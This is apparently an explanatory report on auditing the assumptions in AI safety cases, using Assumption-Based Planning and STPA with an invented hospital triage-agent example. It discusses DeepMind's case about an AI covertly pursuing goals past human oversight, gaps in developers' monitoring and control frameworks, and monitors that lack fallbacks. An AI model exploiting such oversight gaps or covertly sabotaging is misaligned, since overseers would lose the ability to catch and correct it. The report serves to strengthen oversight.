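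The reviewers found little support for the premise about human oversight. DeepMind labels its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph claiming that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. They called this an intuitive analogy and looked for counterexamples. The CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it.

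CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths. Google's checks may be stronger than either company's, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerns an AI that covertly pursues its goals. Still, if an honest mistake can get past ordinary oversight and do that much damage, a deliberate change disguised as a mistake might too. To rule this out, DeepMind would need evidence about its own oversight, such as how often its reviewers catch planted harmful changes.

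The case also relies heavily on behavioural tests, which use proxy tasks for real stealth and awareness. The reviewers note that engineers in conventional industries would require specialised development practices and several layers of defence for harms this severe. Even a perfect test of Gemini's stealth would provide no evidence about the layers of defence around the model.

Other gaps made it hard to tell which supports the case relied on. DeepMind did not specify whether "AI model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not explain what would make the case expire. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. They still praised it as unusually explicit compared with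 most public justifications, and that explicitness allowed them to find the oversight premise.

### Controls with nobody named to operate them

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps across several developers' documents. They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers apply to a system that still exists mainly as a description. Analysts start with a document explaining who is in control, what they may do and what information they receive, and check whether it is complete and consistent. No AI developer publishes exactly such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one for an imaginary company that uses an AI coding agent internally, drawing on published frameworks, risk reports, technical documents and laws.

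They then went through it twice. In the first pass, they laid out the controls in a model with 21 rows. A complete control has someone to operate it, an action that person can take, feedback showing what is happening, and an understanding of the system good enough to base decisions on. When the sources didn't describe an element of governance, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, including research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They turned every "unknown" into a specific request for disclosure.

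The sources described tools such as access controls, sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) and monitors in fair detail. The doubts about these tools were mostly about quantity: whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for a fast-acting agent, whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code, and which kinds of code the monitoring excludes.

Above the tools, the description thinned out. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

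- keeping the access rules up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The sources also did not identify who writes the policies that the access controls, command lists, automated code tests and sandboxes enforce. A sandbox that works perfectly can still enforce an outdated policy.

Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in authority. The sources named someone who could expand the AI's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. In the hospital example, this would mean naming the manager who can let the agent answer a new kind of message, but not the one who can withdraw that permission when two of the three nurses are ill. Even if the staff on duty all agreed that the agent should do less, they would still have to find out whom to call.

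Google's framework shows a similar imbalance. An "appropriate governance function" must approve a model that has reached a dangerous capability level before external release. After release, Google may update its safety cases, risk assessments and safeguards, but the framework does not mention withdrawing the model or name anyone who could. A new safeguard could amount to a restriction, so Google may have the power to act even though the framework does not describe it. OpenAI is clearer about who decides on safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends them, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process still leaves open who acts if a safeguard stops working overnight.

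The figure of 50 does not measure any company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn the model differently, and they used a language model to help parse the source material. Combining several developers' documents can also hide gaps, because one company's documents may supply a detail that the others omit. SaferAI researchers contributed to this study, the framework scores and the DeepMind review, so the three are less independent than they look. The four missing names are more useful than the total because anyone can check them against a particular developer's documents.

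### Whether silence means absence

Developers can reasonably reply that a public framework is a summary, and a 20-page policy would not normally include the on-call rota. Carlucci and colleagues accept that a company may well have people responsible for these controls without publishing who they are.

Recent events support that reply, because they show that companies can have safeguards their published documents don't mention. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some training while it extended its monitoring, and Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks, so somebody at each company evidently had the authority to reduce activity. OpenAI also has at least one fallback that is missing from its governance framework. It halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety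 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

But a developer can also be mistaken about its own safeguards. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifiers among the protections for its most capable models. Those classifiers were switched off for contractors' conversations at the time, and Anthropic had not noticed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. So when a public document leaves a question unanswered, it may be that nobody inside the company has asked it either.

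When a short framework doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The same omission from a detailed risk report is stronger evidence, because the developer would have been more likely to mention it there. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a monitor has a fallback. If developers with a fallback mention it in a short framework 30% of the time, finding no mention should lower the estimate from 50% to about 41%. If they would mention it 90% of the time in a long technical appendix about that monitor, finding no mention there should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

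If safety depends on a monitor having a fallback, and the safety case gives no reason to believe the fallback exists, then the conclusion is unsupported. A reviewer can establish this just by reading the document. The reviewer doesn't also have to show that the company's monitor has no fallback, which can rarely be proved from a public document.

### What disclosure could settle

For each safeguard that a safety claim relies on, a few facts would answer most of these doubts: who operates it, during which hours, how much of the AI's activity it covers, how long it takes to act on an alert, how many alerts the staff can handle at the busiest time, and what the AI does if the safeguard is unavailable. Carlucci and colleagues would add the number and age of exceptions to the rules, since exceptions tend to accumulate. Each answer should be supported by a log or test result, because another description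 alone would have the same weakness as the original.

Some of this information would help an attacker. Anyone who knows that an AI keeps working when its monitor is down has a reason to bring the monitor down. The model itself may also read the published document. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but the public version omits them to keep them out of search engines and training data, from which a future model could learn them. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit.

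Security is a weaker reason for not saying who is responsible. OpenAI has published the roles of its advisory group, leadership and board committee, and an attacker seems to gain little from knowing which team can restrict a model. Publishing broad figures, such as the median time from alert to action, also seems fairly safe. Anthropic has disclosed more than that by publishing its sampling rates.

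Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure for sensitive details. The public would see totals or redacted figures, and an auditor, such as a government AI institute, would see the full operating data in confidence. Something like this has begun voluntarily. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, received nonpublic evidence from Anthropic for its review of the Opus 4.6 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of Anthropic's August report, relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. A reviewer who sees only the report, and not the system,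 can judge whether the argument is coherent but can't check that the logs are arriving.

A customer can sometimes learn more than the public can. The hospital group could ask the vendor of its checking model for last month's longest outage and slowest hour, and ask the agent's host whether the agent keeps answering patients when the checker does not respond. Both questions are specific enough to put in a contract. If a vendor declines to answer, the hospital group should record the point as unknown and not base a safety claim on it.

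## Carrying out an assumption audit

Before the hospital group can question its vendors, it has to know which answers its safety depends on. An assumption audit is a systematic review that draws out, states, ranks and assigns the assumptions in a safety case. It produces an assumption register, which lists each assumption with its evidence, owner, warning sign and fallback. The audit has five steps:

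1. Trace every safeguard to the supports it needs.
2. Write each assumption as a sentence with a quantity, a duration and an owner.
3. Negate the sentence and ask what happens to the safety claim.
4. Rank the assumption by how much rests on it and how easily it could fail.
5. Find evidence for it, add a fallback, or narrow the safety claim.

Much of the method for an assumption audit comes from Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning by extending current trends, which works poorly when the future is very uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from an existing plan and look for the beliefs about the world that it relies on. A safety case also relies on beliefs about the future, so the method carries over fairly well.

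### Finding the assumptions and writing them down

Suppose the hospital group claims that a patient with an urgent problem hears from a nurse within 30 minutes, even if the agent mistakes the message for a routine one. The safeguards are the checking model, the three nurses and the stop control. The auditor lists what each one needs. The nurses need screens, a working login and enough colleagues on shift. The checking model needs a copy of the agent's replies and a server in the same cloud region as the agent.

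The safety case will mention only some of these assumptions. Dewar and colleagues studied a draft Army doctrine by reading the documents and interviewing its developers, and agreed with the developers on 23 underlying assumptions, of which 15 were explicit and 8 implicit. Of the examples they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important.

An implicit assumption may be one that nobody has noticed or one that people know about but avoid mentioning. The doctrine's developers did not realize they were assuming that US long-range weapons would at least match any enemy's. They also assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, which would be awkward for an army to question in writing. In the hospital example, a similarly awkward assumption might be that the finance department won't cut the third nurse. An auditor is more likely to hear about that in a private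 conversation than in a review meeting.

Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that express a choice. An army that decides to stress offensive operations must believe something about its enemies, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals very little, since no army would plan to train bad ones. In the hospital's safety case, "We provide high-quality review" is a promise like that. "Nurses read only the messages that the checker flags" is a choice, and it makes sense only if the checker receives every message and flags the right ones.

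Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of an assumption, so a plausible statement still goes on the list, even though people often defend such statements as facts. Their example is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. "The checking service is reliable" is also an assumption, and can be rewritten for the register as "In every hour of the contract year, the checker returns a verdict on at least 99% of messages within five minutes." The assumption's owner should be someone who would find out if it stopped being true and could act on it.

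### What the diagram records and what it hides

If the safety case is written in Goal Structuring Notation, an auditor can begin with the assumption symbols but should also read the context symbols. Graydon (2014) shows in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that the notation's definitions allow several readings of a context symbol. Suppose a claim about a hospital's nurses has "Nurse staffing plan" attached as context. This could mean that the hospital is staffed as the plan describes, identify which plan the claim is about, or refer the reader to a document for details. The auditor has an assumption to check only under the first reading.

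Under the official guidance, context should not carry information that a claim's truth depends on. Yet Graydon found that in one well-known style of safety argument, attaching a hazard list as context amounts to claiming that the list is the right one and is complete. A practical response is to ask, for each context symbol, what the document would have to contain for the argument to work, and to state the answer as an assumption.

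The notation shows how much of the argument depends on an assumption, but only if someone has already thought of that assumption. The SCSC standard states that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice that something is missing. STPA can help find missing assumptions because it starts from the system instead of the argument.

### Negating and ranking

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the organisation's plans. By this test, the Army's assumption that it would fight alongside allies was unimportant, even though it had spent heavily on preparing to do so, because its doctrine would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because its doctrine would be in serious trouble if they were not.

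For a safety case, the auditor asks whether the safety claim would be false or unsupported if the assumption were false. "The agent answers routine questions within ten seconds" fails this test, because a slower agent would annoy patients without delaying a nurse. "Flagged messages reach the nurses' screens within two minutes" passes it. An assumption can be false in several ways, so the auditor negates each part of the sentence. The messages might never arrive, arrive an hour late, or arrive only at screens in a locked office.

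Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing", a term safety engineers would probably find more natural. The method ranks load-bearing assumptions by how vulnerable they are, meaning whether a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. Plausible is a much lower bar than likely, and two of the hospital's nurses catching the same flu during a one-year contract easily meets it. A load-bearing assumption that is hard to break, such as the hospital continuing to employ nurses at all, can go at the bottom of the list. Estimates of failure rates can refine the order later.

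The number of load-bearing assumptions also matters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. This calculation treats the components as independent, and the researchers caution that other argument structures could do better. The result is still a good reason to remove a load-bearing assumption where possible, for instance by adding a fallback so that safety no longer depends on that assumption alone.

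### Evidence, a fallback or a smaller claim

For each assumption near the top of the list, the hospital group has three options. It can look for evidence, such as a log of how long flagged messages take to arrive. It can change something so that the assumption is more likely to hold or its failure does less harm. Or it can make a weaker safety claim.

Assumption-Based Planning distinguishes shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, a dinner depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. Similarly, hiring a relief nurse is shaping, and programming the agent to hold its replies when too few nurses are on duty is hedging, which the register would list as a fallback. Dewar notes that planners usually find shaping actions easier to think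 of, so an audit can end up with many plans to prevent failures and few to cope with them.

The method also calls for signposts, listed in the register as warning signs, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. A signpost has to be unambiguous, such as "fewer than three nurses confirmed an hour before the shift" rather than "staffing pressures", so that people act on it instead of arguing about whether it has occurred. Someone has to watch for these signs once the system is live.

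Sometimes the only honest option is to narrow the claim. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues began with a proposal to use Gemini throughout the fictional company and could not make the case for it. They cut the proposal down to a coding agent for one team and added controls. Even then, they could only support a decision to fund more controls and evidence and leave deployment for later. The hospital group might likewise limit its claim to weekday hours, or let the agent answer only questions about appointments.

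Any of these changes can introduce new assumptions. Waymo's fix for dark traffic signals, for instance, assumes that someone marks the right area quickly. So the auditor should put each new fallback through the same five steps before relying on it.

### Attacking the argument with defeaters

Assumption-Based Planning starts from beliefs about the world, while a search for defeaters starts from the argument and tries to break it. The search can therefore find bad reasoning and weak evidence as well as doubtful assumptions. Some writers add a third type of defeater, the undermining defeater, to the rebutting and undercutting ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, if the nurses knew they were being timed, a trial showing that they clear 15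 messages an hour may be weak evidence of their pace on an ordinary Tuesday night.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for their method, calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of every one the case has answered. There is less agreement on how to do the search. Barrett and colleagues suggest borrowing from HAZOP, a technique that chemical engineers use to find hazards by applying a fixed list of words to each part of a plant. An auditor could apply "none", "late", "too many" and "wrong place" to each claim, piece of evidence and assumption. Barrett and colleagues also suggest investigating any unease a decision-maker feels and recording it as a defeater if it persists.

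Their own list for RobotCorp includes a doubt that applies to almost any set of safeguards. The draft case claimed that four protective properties were jointly sufficient, which is true only if no single failure can defeat all four. They rated this doubt as high in severity and left it open. A line-by-line check of the assumptions under each property might have missed it, because nothing was wrong with any of the four on its own.

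Gohar and Hunter (2025) found that people search for defeaters without any common structure, so in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* they sorted known defeaters into seven broad categories. The results of a search depend heavily on who takes part. A team can also fill its record with easy objections, refute them all and look rigorous. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of gaming and, after a review of 46 papers, proposes a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the defeater and what they know about the subject, which version of the system it concerns, why it is serious, what risk remains after the fix and what should prompt another look. Remaining risk and prompts for another look would also be useful additions to any assumption register.

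Barrett, Fox and colleagues prioritise defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove right and how much work it would take to settle. By those criteria, the hospital should check early whether a power cut at the console disables the stop control, since an afternoon's work could settle it.

### The hospital's register

The table shows the top of the hospital's register, with the most urgent assumptions first. The entries are invented, like the rest of the example.

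| | Assumption | Owner | Evidence so far | Warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | During the contract year, no fault in the cloud region stops the checker for more than five minutes while the agent keeps replying | Digital services manager | None; both models share the region | No signal from the checker for two minutes | Agent holds its replies and shows patients the urgent phone number |
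| 2 | Three trained nurses are on duty in every hour that the agent replies to patients | Nurse manager | Rota shows two nights with gaps last month | Fewer than three confirmed an hour before the shift | Agent answers only appointment questions |
| 3 | The checker flags no more than 45 messages in any hour | Nurse manager | Average is 30; nobody has looked up the busiest hour | 40 flags in an hour | A fourth nurse, on call |
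| 4 | The company whose model the checking vendor uses gives 30 days' notice before changing it | Contracts manager | None; the hospital has no contract with that company | Share of messages flagged leaves the 4–6% range for two hours | Agent holds its replies until staff have tested a sample |
| 5 | The checker returns 99% of verdicts within five minutes in every hour | Digital services manager | Vendor's monthly average only | Any verdict takes longer than three minutes | Agent holds the reply until the verdict arrives |
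| 6 | Flagged messages reach the nurses' screens within two minutes, day and night | Network manager | None | A test message, sent every ten minutes, arrives late | Alerts by mobile phone |
| 7 | Nurses are never locked out of patient records for more than ten minutes | Network manager | Last year's longest lockout was 25 minutes | Two failed logins in a row | Emergency accounts that work without the login provider |
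| 8 | The stop command halts the agent within one minute at any hour | Duty manager | One daytime test at installation | A monthly test takes longer than a minute | The host's emergency line |

The first line is at the top because the failure would be silent and the hospital has no evidence against it. The seventh is already false, so the group must either install the emergency accounts or relax the limit to 25 minutes. The longer limit would leave a nurse only five minutes to read the message and reply.

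Line 4 concerns the vendor's own supplier. The hospital buys its checker from a company that built the product on someone else's model, and that supplier may never have heard of the hospital. If an update made the model more cautious, so that it flagged 8% of messages instead of 5%, the nurses would receive 48 an hour, and they can handle 45. An update that lowered the rate to 2% would be more worrying. The nurses would receive only 12 messages an hour and might welcome the lighter load, while some urgent messages went unflagged. The warning sign therefore covers both rises and falls in the flag rate.

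### What to ask for in a contract

Several of these lines depend on information that only a vendor has. Ideally, the vendor would supply it in a component safety case, an argument about one part of a system that a buyer can use in a safety case for the whole. Barrett and colleagues call it a major structural problem that frontier AI developers don't provide these, because every customer must then design and justify its own controls.

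The DeepMind case for Gemini would not have suited RobotCorp even if it had not relied on Google's own oversight, because it concerned harms on the scale of $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, and a hospital would be concerned about harm to a single patient.

Besides conditions of use, Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply an analysis of how the model can fail and test results that apply to an identified version. Adapted to the hospital and extended to infrastructure, the contract should ask for:

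- the conditions under which the vendor's safety claims hold, and what the hospital has to do to meet them
- known ways in which the service fails, and what it does when one of its own safeguards is unavailable
- the version that each test result applies to, with notice of any change and time to retest
- response times and outages for each hour, since a monthly average can conceal a bad night
- the largest load the service can handle, including when other customers are busy too
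- the companies that the service cannot run without, where they host it, and notice if either changes
- a person with authority to suspend the service at any hour, and a maximum time to reach them
- permission to test what happens when the service is slow or absent

RobotCorp's draft rules show how a buyer can use version information. If the model changes, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent loses permission to add code to the product until staff have revalidated it.

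A single hospital group may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large AI company. It might do better with the checking vendor, which is probably smaller, or by negotiating together with other hospitals. If a vendor refuses, the hospital can still, on its own side, block the agent's replies whenever the checker stops responding.

### How audits fail

The best-known failure is to write the argument after everyone has decided that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod loss, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. One way to recognize a paper exercise is to ask what the audit changed. If the hospital's auditors finish without changing a rota, a setting or a claim, either nothing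 needed changing, which is unlikely, or they started too late to make a difference.

A list can also grow too long for anyone to act on. Dewar and colleagues give no firm limit, but say that 2,000 important assumptions is clearly too many. They advise against cutting early, because the check for vulnerability will shorten the list anyway. If it is still too long, the auditor can apply a stricter test for what counts as load-bearing. Dewar and colleagues would have senior managers make that decision, or at least take part in it, because leaving an assumption off the list means accepting the risk that it fails.

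An audit can also miss assumptions that the reviewers share with the authors. A hospital's network manager and its digital services manager, for example, may both take the cloud region for granted because they chose it together. Dewar recommends showing the list of assumptions to an outsider with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", and reports that people often find critical omissions this way. Barrett, Fox and colleagues would bring in outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. At the hospital, a night-shift nurse might be as useful in this role as a consultant.

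### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the safety case itself is the problem. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects to basing regulation on such arguments. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she added that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Without a way to counter this bias, she expects safety cases to be less effective than prescriptive rules based on past experience.

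Her criticism applies well to infrastructure assumptions. An author told to show that nurses catch the agent's mistakes will naturally collect results from a trial of nurses. The sickness records that could undermine the conclusion are in another department, and the task doesn't require the author to look for them.

Other engineers have disputed parts of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one engineer saw no systematic bias among safety-case assessors and reported that companies give assessors and aviation certifiers the same arguments for the same equipment. Another message in that thread pointed out that a system can be safe even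 when the argument for it has many gaps, but a hospital that has only the argument to go on couldn't tell whether the system was safe.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper, called this a "bold statement". Comparing industries is a weak test of safety cases anyway, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any regulator.

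Supporters of Assurance 2.0 say that an active search for defeaters, together with counter-cases, reduces confirmation bias, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Giving someone the job of proving a safety case's authors wrong probably does help. But Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

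Leveson's alternative is hard to apply to AI agents because there is little past experience from which to write rules about them, but there is plenty of experience with power cuts, staff shortages and network failures. A hospital could reasonably follow fixed rules for the supporting infrastructure, such as requiring backup power for the console and limiting the wait for a reviewer, and use a safety argument only for questions that no rule covers yet.

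### Does any of this find more problems?

There is little evidence that an assumption audit finds problems a team would otherwise miss. A convincing experiment would give the same safety case to similar teams, have only some of them carry out an audit, and count the real problems each team found. None of the work described here does that. The DeepMind review found serious defeaters, but it had no comparison group, so we don't know what six able people would have found in three months without the method.

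The developers are fairly open about how little evidence there is that the methods work. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, so they settle for asking whether planners find it useful. Dewar's impression from practice is that a typical application uncovers one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. A 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found a similar lack of testing in related research, where people who propose ways to calculate confidence usually offer a plausible worked example instead of a controlled experiment.

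Language models may make such experiments easier to run. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether language models could find defeaters in two case studies, an idea earlier researchers had proposed but not evaluated. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini claims from an engineering project and compared the defeaters they produced. Both identified similar core risks, and each raised some the other did not. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. He also worried that long, persuasive lists could overwhelm reviewers and replace their own thinking.

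Bloomfield borrowed a technique from wildlife surveys to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed. Biologists tag some fish, release them, and count how many tagged ones appear in a second catch. The overlap between the models' findings, on an overall list of 40 defeaters, suggested a total of about 70. He called the figure speculative and said the numbers were not meaningful in themselves.

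The hospital could try the same thing with two auditors working separately. If one lists 12 load-bearing assumptions, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate depends on the auditors working independently. Two people with the same training tend to find and miss the same assumptions, which makes the estimate too low, so a nurse and a network engineer would be a better pair than two network engineers.

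## Using STPA to find assumptions the argument never mentions

An assumption audit works best on assumptions that are at least implied in the safety argument. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) can expose an assumption even if the safety case never mentions it. The analyst diagrams who controls what, then works out how each command could cause harm.

One of the opening examples in the STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) involves an infrastructure assumption. In 2013, two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had expected a cell to vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to send smoke outside, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. Anyone relying on this system to remove smoke was assuming that it would have power during a battery malfunction.

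### From losses to a drawing of who controls what

STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what they hear back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the ways each command could cause a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

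A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hospital group, it is a patient coming to harm because an urgent message went unanswered. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The hospital has two:

- A patient with an urgent problem has waited more than 30 minutes without hearing from a nurse.
- Patients are receiving replies that nobody has checked, and no software has either.

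"Network failure" is a cause, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the first step because an analyst who begins with one broken part can easily overlook less obvious ways of reaching the same state. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "every reply gets checked", and adds a second for when the first fails, such as "if replies go unchecked, someone must find out and limit the harm".

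In the control structure, a controller is a person or program that gives commands, and feedback is what it learns about the thing it controls. Each controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of that thing. The hospital's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Staffing and the agent's duties | Set the rota; decide which messages the agent may answer | Monthly reports |
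| Duty manager | The agent | Stop it; release it | Calls from nurses; a status light on the console |
| Agent's host | The servers that run the agent | Start, restart or move the agent | Automatic health checks |
| Nurses | Care of patients with urgent problems | Call the patient; correct a reply | Messages that the checker has flagged |
| Agent | Routine replies | Sort a message; send a reply | Incoming messages |

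The checking model has no row of its own because it gives no commands. It is part of the nurses' feedback, but the table lists no way for the nurses to know whether it is running. The table also shows that both the duty manager and the host can start and stop the agent, and that neither learns what the other has done.

Finding problems this early is common. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a four-box control structure for a real Google system. The team saw at once that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions. Most of Google's control structures have 10 to 15 boxes, far fewer than in the data flow diagrams that software engineers usually draw.

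The drawing stays small partly because it leaves out the infrastructure. In the handbook's example, a drone pilot's command may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio and a satellite, but the first drawing shows only an arrow from pilot to drone. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow does not mean the radio will always work. The analyst has to add the equipment back during the fourth step, so someone who runs out of time after the third may have a list of unsafe commands but no analysis of networks or power.

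### Four ways to get "stop the agent" wrong

The hospital's stop control works as a hold, so the agent stays stopped until the duty manager releases it. For this command, the analyst takes each form of unsafe control and looks for a situation in which it would cause a hazard.

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The duty manager does not stop the agent while the checker is down | Unchecked replies |
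| Given when it causes harm | The duty manager stops the agent while it is working normally, with only three nurses to read the messages | Long waits |
| Given at the wrong time | The duty manager stops the agent 40 minutes after the checker goes down | Both |
| Wrong duration | The duty manager releases the agent before the nurses have dealt with the messages that went unchecked, or leaves it stopped for hours after the problem is over | Both |

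The second row is the most likely to be missing from a safety case, because people tend to think of stopping an AI as the safe choice. The hospital receives 600 messages an hour, and the nurses can handle 45 an hour. After an hour without the agent, 555 messages would be waiting, which is more than 12 hours' work, and nobody would know which were urgent. So a safety case that presents the stop command as its last line of defence also assumes that somebody can take over the sorting.

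A 40-minute delay also causes problems. In that time the agent handles 400 messages, about 20 of which the checker would normally flag. Any urgent messages from the first ten minutes will already have passed the 30-minute limit.

Each entry has to describe the real situation and leave out what the controller believes about it. "The duty manager does not stop the agent because the console shows no problem" mixes up the unsafe action with one of its causes. Analysts identify the causes in the next step, and there may be several. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a backup exists, because the backup may not work when needed.

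If the hospital had separate "stop" and "restart" commands, neither would have a duration. The analyst would instead examine "restart" separately and find the same problem as a restart that comes too early or too late.

### Where a lost support shows up

A lost support can show up in three places in the control structure.

It can delay feedback or block it entirely. Leveson and Thomas single out the controller that falls back on a default when it receives none. A nurse does this by assuming that an empty screen means there are no urgent messages. If flags arrive at random, averaging 30 an hour, fewer than 1% of the gaps between them should last ten minutes or more. A silence that long is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a busy nurse may welcome the break and not check for one.

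It can break the path a command takes. The duty manager makes the right decision in time, but the command gets lost or delayed, or reaches a machine that cannot carry it out.

A controller can also have an outdated picture of the system. Missing feedback often causes this, but it can happen while every connection is working, for instance if a console displays the last command instead of what the agent is doing.

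The table works through these for the hospital. Each scenario leads to a requirement.

| Support | Where it shows up | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Missing feedback | The hospital's internet connection drops. The nurses' screens show an empty list, as they would in a quiet spell. Nobody asks the duty manager to stop the agent, and it carries on replying from the cloud. | Within two minutes of losing contact with the checker, the screens show a warning and the duty manager's phone rings. |
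| Power | Broken command path | A power cut turns off the nurses' screens and the console. The duty manager decides to stop the agent but has nothing to send the command from. | The duty manager can stop the agent within one minute from a device that uses neither the hospital's power nor its network. |
| Staff | Late feedback | Two nurses are ill, and the third can clear only 15 of the 30 flagged messages an hour. The console shows that the agent and checker are running, but not how long messages have been waiting. | The console shows the age of the oldest unread flag and sounds an alarm at ten minutes. |
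| Vendor: the agent's host | Outdated picture | The duty manager stops the agent. The host's recovery software treats this as a fault and restarts it. The console still displays "stopped", because it shows the last command sent. | The host keeps the agent stopped until the hospital releases it, and the console shows whether replies are going out. |
| Vendor: the cloud region | Missing feedback | A fault in the region stops the checker and also the alert service that should report the checker's failure. | The alert service runs outside the region and sounds when the checker's regular signal stops. |

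These are deliberately longer than entries such as "loss of power". Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, because a list doesn't show how they combine. "Loss of power" would also be ambiguous here, since it could mean a power cut at the data centre or at the hospital.

In the staffing scenario, the queue grows by 15 messages an hour. Within half an hour, a newly flagged message will wait half an hour for the nurse. The ten-minute alarm therefore gives the duty manager about 20 minutes to find help.

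The restart scenario shows what STPA can add to an audit. The hospital's register already includes the assumption that a stop command halts the agent within a minute, but not the assumption that the agent then stays stopped. No sentence in the safety case would have led anyone to add the second assumption. It was found because the drawing showed two controllers that could start the same agent.

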